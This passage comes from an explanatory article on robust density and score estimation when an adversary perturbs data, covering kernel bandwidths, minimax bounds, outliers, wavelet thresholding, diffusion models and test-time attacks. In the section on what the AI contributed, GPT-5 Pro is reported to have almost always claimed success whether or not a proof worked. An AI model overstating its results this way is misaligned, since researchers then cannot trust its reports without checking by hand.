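| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.025 | 250 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.005 | 720 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 2,700 | 0.52 |

With $p=s=r=1$, the error reaches its floor after about 100 data points. The floor for a density approaches the floor for the mean, $\varepsilon^2$ (0.0001 at this budget), only as $s$ becomes very large. Using a more accurate instrument to reduce the budget also helps less in high dimensions. With $s=1$ and $r=2$, halving the floor requires cutting the budget by a factor of 2.4 in one dimension and 11 in ten dimensions.

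### When a wider kernel helps

An analyst who ignores perturbations narrows the kernel as data accumulate. With a million points and $p=s=1$, the ordinary bandwidth is 0.01. Suppose an instrument rounds every reading to the nearest 0.02, so no point moves by more than 0.01. A triangular kernel with bandwidth 0.01 then gives twice the true density at each recorded value and zero midway between adjacent values. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the kernel averages over about ten recorded values and the rounding hardly matters.

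The theorem does not cover rounded data, because it assumes that the perturbed density is also smooth. The derivation above does not use this assumption, so the wide kernel's guarantee also holds for rounded data.

If the perturbed density is as smooth as the clean one, the ordinary bandwidth achieves the optimal rate. Smoothing either density changes its value at $x_0$ by about $h^s$, and the two smoothed values differ by at most about $\varepsilon/h^{1+p/r}$. Choosing $h$ to balance these errors shows that the clean and perturbed densities differ at $x_0$ by at most a constant times the square root of the floor. The ordinary, narrower kernel estimates the perturbed density accurately, so its squared error levels off at the same floor, up to a constant. The wider kernel protects against perturbations that make the density rougher, but the analyst must know the rough size of $\varepsilon$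 to set its bandwidth.

### Why no estimator can do better

The lower bound uses two clean densities that the adversary can make indistinguishable. Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ are within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. If the clean density is $f_1$, the adversary perturbs the data to follow $f_2$, and if it is $f_2$, the adversary does nothing. The analyst sees the same data distribution either way, so any estimate of the density at $x_0$ must be wrong by at least half of $|f_1(x_0)-f_2(x_0)|$ in one of the two cases. Chao and Dobriban call the largest such difference, over all such pairs of densities, the modulus of continuity.

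To make the difference large, let $f_1$ be nearly flat around $x_0$, and let $f_2$ be $f_1$ plus a bump of width $h$ and height $h^s$, about the tallest that the smoothness condition allows. Shallow dips around the bump keep the total probability at 1. The next step is to find how large a budget the adversary needs to create the bump.

With $p=s=1$, a density of 1 and $h=0.1$, the bump contains about 1% of the data. For $r=2$, moving 1% of the data a distance of 0.1 requires a budget of $\sqrt{0.01\cdot0.1^2}=0.01$. Shifting all the data near the bump, about 10% of the total, by 0.01 each requires only $\sqrt{0.1\cdot0.01^2}=0.0032$. In general, the second method requires a budget of about $h^{s+1+p/r}$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the same $h$ as the upper bound, so the two bounds match.

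The 2023 proof used a smaller bump than the budget allowed, because it overestimated the budget that a given bump needs. For $p=s=1$, $r=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, its lower bound on the squared error was about 0.002 and its upper bound about 0.046, while the correct value is 0.025. Both bounds were therefore loose, although Chao and Dobriban had conjectured that the upper bound might be sharp.

### What the AI contributed

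GPT-5 Pro suggested the efficient way of making the bump, along with a technique from optimal transport, the Benamou-Brenier formulation, for bounding its cost. Let $g$ be the change in density, let $U$ be a flow whose divergence is $g$, and let the original density be at least $c$ wherever $g$ is non-zero. If $|g|\le c/2$, then

$$W_r^r\ \le\ \Big(\frac2c\Big)^{r-1}\int\|U(x)\|^r\,dx.$$

The upper bound was obtained by following each data point along a straight line to its new position and adding up the changes in its kernel weight, an approach that came from the model. With $p=1$ and $r=2$, this improved the bound on the perturbation error from $\varepsilon/h^2$ to $\varepsilon/h^{3/2}$.

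Dobriban checked the arguments by hand and found that the model cited results that covered only Euclidean distance, skipped steps that sometimes took days to fill in, and almost always reported success whether or not a proof worked. The hardest step was showing that the density stays bounded as the points move, and the model completed it only after Dobriban supplied a sketch. (The counting argument above avoids this step because it needs only the clean density to be bounded.) The work took hundreds of queries over a few weeks, and Dobriban estimates that it could have taken several months without the model.

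One extract in the note shows why checking mattered. The model's early version of the lemma for $r=2$ has the constant $2c$ instead of $2/c$, which makes the bound 100 times too small for a density of 0.1. The final lemma has the correct constant.

### Outliers instead of small movements

Under Huber contamination, $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of outliers. If all of them land at $x_0$, they add about $\varepsilon/h^p$ to the kernel estimate. Balancing this against the smoothing bias gives a bandwidth of $\varepsilon^{1/(s+p)}$ and a squared error of $\varepsilon^{2s/(s+p)}$. In one dimension, this matches the minimax rate that Liu and Gao proved in 2017, which Uppal, Singh and Póczos (2020) recount in *Robust Density Estimation under Besov IPMs*. With $s=p=1$ and 1% outliers, the lowest achievable squared error is about 0.01, which takes about 1,000 data points to reach.

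Smoothing is therefore optimal for estimating the density at a single point against both kinds of adversary. Dobriban contrasts the two more sharply, writing that smoothing and averaging can be very sensitive to outliers and that Huber's model calls for median-type methods. That is right for the sample mean, but in a kernel density estimate each observation contributes at most the kernel's height divided by $nh^p$.

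The methods differ when the loss covers the whole density. Uppal and colleagues use a family of losses called integral probability metrics. Each is the largest difference, over a set of test functions, between a function's average under the estimated distribution and its average under the true one. Test functions with values between 0 and 1 give the total variation distance, and those with a slope of at most 1 give the Wasserstein distance with $r=1$.

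The table applies their rates to a one-dimensional density with $s=1$ and 1% outliers within a bounded range. The errors are not squared, and the figures omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Loss | Error from outliers | Value at $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Data points at which outliers start to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| Wasserstein, $r=1$ | $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 | 10,000 |
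| Root of the integrated squared error | between $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ and $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ | 0.032 to 0.046 | 10,000 to 32,000 |
| Largest error at any point | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.1 | 1,000 |

Total variation is not very sensitive to a narrow spike of outliers because the spike has little total probability, however tall it is. The largest error at any point depends on the spike's height, so it is the most sensitive of the four losses.

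### Choosing among smooth candidates

For the integrated squared error, Uppal and colleagues' upper and lower bounds don't match, and they conjecture that a better estimator exists. When a kernel estimate uses a single bandwidth $h$, outliers at one spot create a spike of height $\varepsilon/h$, and increasing $h$ to lower the spike also blurs the density everywhere else. The best choice of $h$ gives an error of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

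An analyst can do better by ruling out densities with spikes. Suppose the analyst has unlimited data and picks, from all densities with slope at most $L$, the one closest in total variation to the distribution of the data. The clean density is a candidate and lies within $\varepsilon$ of that distribution, so the chosen density lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the clean one. Because both have limited slopes, a difference of height $a$ between them must cover an area of at least about $a^2$. That area is at most about $\varepsilon$, so the height is at most about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The integrated squared error is at most the height times the area, or about $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, and its square root matches the lower bound in the table. At 1% contamination, the integrated squared error falls from about 0.0022 to 0.001, ignoring constants.

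This shows that selection can close the gap when data are plentiful, but it gives no practical algorithm. Uppal and colleagues describe an earlier estimator by Chen, Gao and Ren that selects this way, testing every pair in a list of candidates that approximates the whole class. It achieves the optimal rate in total variation, but nobody can run it in practice.

Uppal and colleagues instead use wavelet thresholding, which runs in time proportional to the sample size. A wavelet is a short oscillation at a particular place and scale, and the density is a weighted sum of wavelets. The method estimates each weight by an average over the data and sets small weights at fine scales to zero, since they are probably noise.

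Thresholding mainly protects against sampling noise. The cut-off is proportional to $\sqrt{j/n}$, where $j$ is the scale level, and does not depend on the fraction of outliers. A spike of outliers produces large coefficients, which pass the cut-off. Uppal and colleagues prove that the error of thresholding methods depends on $\varepsilon$ in the same way as that of linear methods, for densities whose roughness can be concentrated in a few places and losses that heavily penalize large local errors.

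For example, suppose the density's slope is bounded only in mean square, and the loss is the fourth root of the integrated fourth power of the error. The sampling error is then about $n^{-1/3}$ with thresholding and $n^{-0.3}$ with the best linear method. With a million data points these are 0.010 and 0.016, but 1% contamination adds about 0.1 to either. At this sample size, the choice of method matters much only if outliers make up less than about 0.025% of the data.

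Restricting the outliers helps much more. If they have a bounded density, so that they can't pile up at one spot, their contribution to the error falls to $\varepsilon$ for every loss that Uppal and colleagues consider. The largest error in the table then drops from 0.1 to 0.01. Assuming that the outlier density is also smooth brings no further improvement. In this setting, a version of thresholding achieves the optimal rate even when the smoothness of the clean density is unknown.

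### Estimating the score under a shift

Diffusion models learn the score, the gradient of the log-density, instead of the density itself. Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, ask how well an analyst can estimate it when the data at deployment differ from the training data. They consider the process

$$X_t=e^{-t/2}X_0+\sqrt{1-e^{-t}}\,Z,$$

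where $Z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The analyst has $n$ samples from a distribution $p_0$, and an adversary picks a distribution $q_0$ within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of it, with $r=2$. The loss is the squared difference between the estimated score and the score of the noisy version of $q_0$, averaged over the shifted data and over times from $t_0$ to $T$. For data in $d$ dimensions within a bounded region, small $t_0$, budgets up to $\sqrt{t_0}$ and enough samples, the minimax rate is

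$$\frac{1}{T-t_0}\Big(\frac{1}{n\,t_0^{d/2}}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{t_0}\Big).$$

The noise acts as the kernel, and its standard deviation at time $t_0$, about $\sqrt{t_0}$, is the bandwidth $h$. The two terms are then proportional to $1/(nh^d)$, the variance of a kernel estimate, and $(\varepsilon/h)^2$, the error from the shift. There is no smoothing bias, because the target is the score of the noisy data. The error from the shift is also smaller than the $(\varepsilon/h^{1+d/2})^2$ for the density at one point, because the loss averages over the whole distribution and the adversary gains nothing by concentrating on one small region.

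The quadratic dependence on $\varepsilon$ arises because two Gaussians, both with variance $v$ in every direction and with centres a distance $a$ apart, have a KL divergence of $a^2/(2v)$. Adding Gaussian noise of variance about $t_0$ to two distributions within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ therefore reduces their KL divergence to at most about $\varepsilon^2/(2t_0)$. By an identity for this process, the total score error after $t_0$ is at most twice the KL divergence at $t_0$ between the noisy shifted distribution and the noisy version of the analyst's estimate.

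Luo and colleagues achieve the rate with an explicit estimator. It puts equal weight on each data point and adds a broad Gaussian to keep the estimated density from getting too close to zero. For one-dimensional data within 1 of the origin and $t_0=0.005$, the Gaussian has the same weight as about 23 extra data points. Unlike the wide kernel, this estimator can be computed without knowing $\varepsilon$.

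They also bound the KL divergence between the noisy shifted distribution and the output of a diffusion model that uses this score. This divergence is the model's excess average NLL on the noisy shifted data. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ in the same example, the shift contributes at most 0.02 nats and the sampling error at most about $33/n$ nats, so the shift's bound is the larger of the two after about 1,650 samples. Reducing $t_0$ to 0.0005 raises the shift's bound to 0.2 nats. The guarantee is therefore not useful for the original, noiseless density.

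In high dimensions, the sampling term dominates unless the sample is very large. For ten-dimensional data within 1 of the origin, again with $t_0=0.005$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the upper bound on the sampling error falls below the bound on the error from the shift only after about $4\times10^{15}$ samples. If the training data lie in an unknown two-dimensional plane, a modified estimator needs about 120,000 samples. The shift term is the same in both cases, because the adversary can move the data out of the plane.

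The upper and lower bounds match only in how they scale. Their constants for the shift term in the score error differ by a factor of about 8,000, so the theory does not determine the actual error at a given budget.

Luo and colleagues train on reference data and test on shifted data, but their result also applies to training on perturbed data and testing on clean data. The Wasserstein distance is symmetric, so $p_0$ can be the observed, perturbed distribution and $q_0$ the clean one. The same estimator then recovers the clean score with the same error bound, provided the observed data stay within the bounded region. The lower bound also holds, since many clean distributions are compatible with the same perturbed data.

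The theory covers only one noise process, run backwards in continuous time. Luo and colleagues show that a neural network can approximate their estimator, but they do not establish when ordinary training would find such a network.

### Attacks at test time

An adversary may also perturb the evaluation point instead of the training data. Under such a test-time attack, the analyst wants the clean density at the original point $x$ but receives $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$. Peng and Yang named density estimation under these attacks an open question in 2025. The result on scores comes close to this question, but there the target shifts along with the data.

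If $s=1$, moving a point changes the density by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the attack adds at most that much to the ordinary estimation error. Some loss is unavoidable, because the adversary can move two points that are $2\varepsilon$ apart to their midpoint, where the estimate has only one value. If the densities at the two original points differ by $2L\varepsilon$, the estimate is wrong by at least $L\varepsilon$ for one of them. The largest squared error over a range of points therefore has a floor of order $\varepsilon^2$, or 0.0001 when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=1$. When the training data were perturbed by the same average amount, the floors were hundreds of times higher, at 0.025 and 0.046.

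The argument does not carry over to the NLL. Suppose the analyst knows exactly that the density is triangular, $1-|x|$ between −1 and 1. At 0.99 the density is 0.01 and the NLL is 4.6 nats. Moving the point by 0.01, to 1, lowers the density by only 0.01, but the density is then zero and the NLL is infinite. It is unclear whether anyone has since found a minimax rate for the NLL under such attacks.
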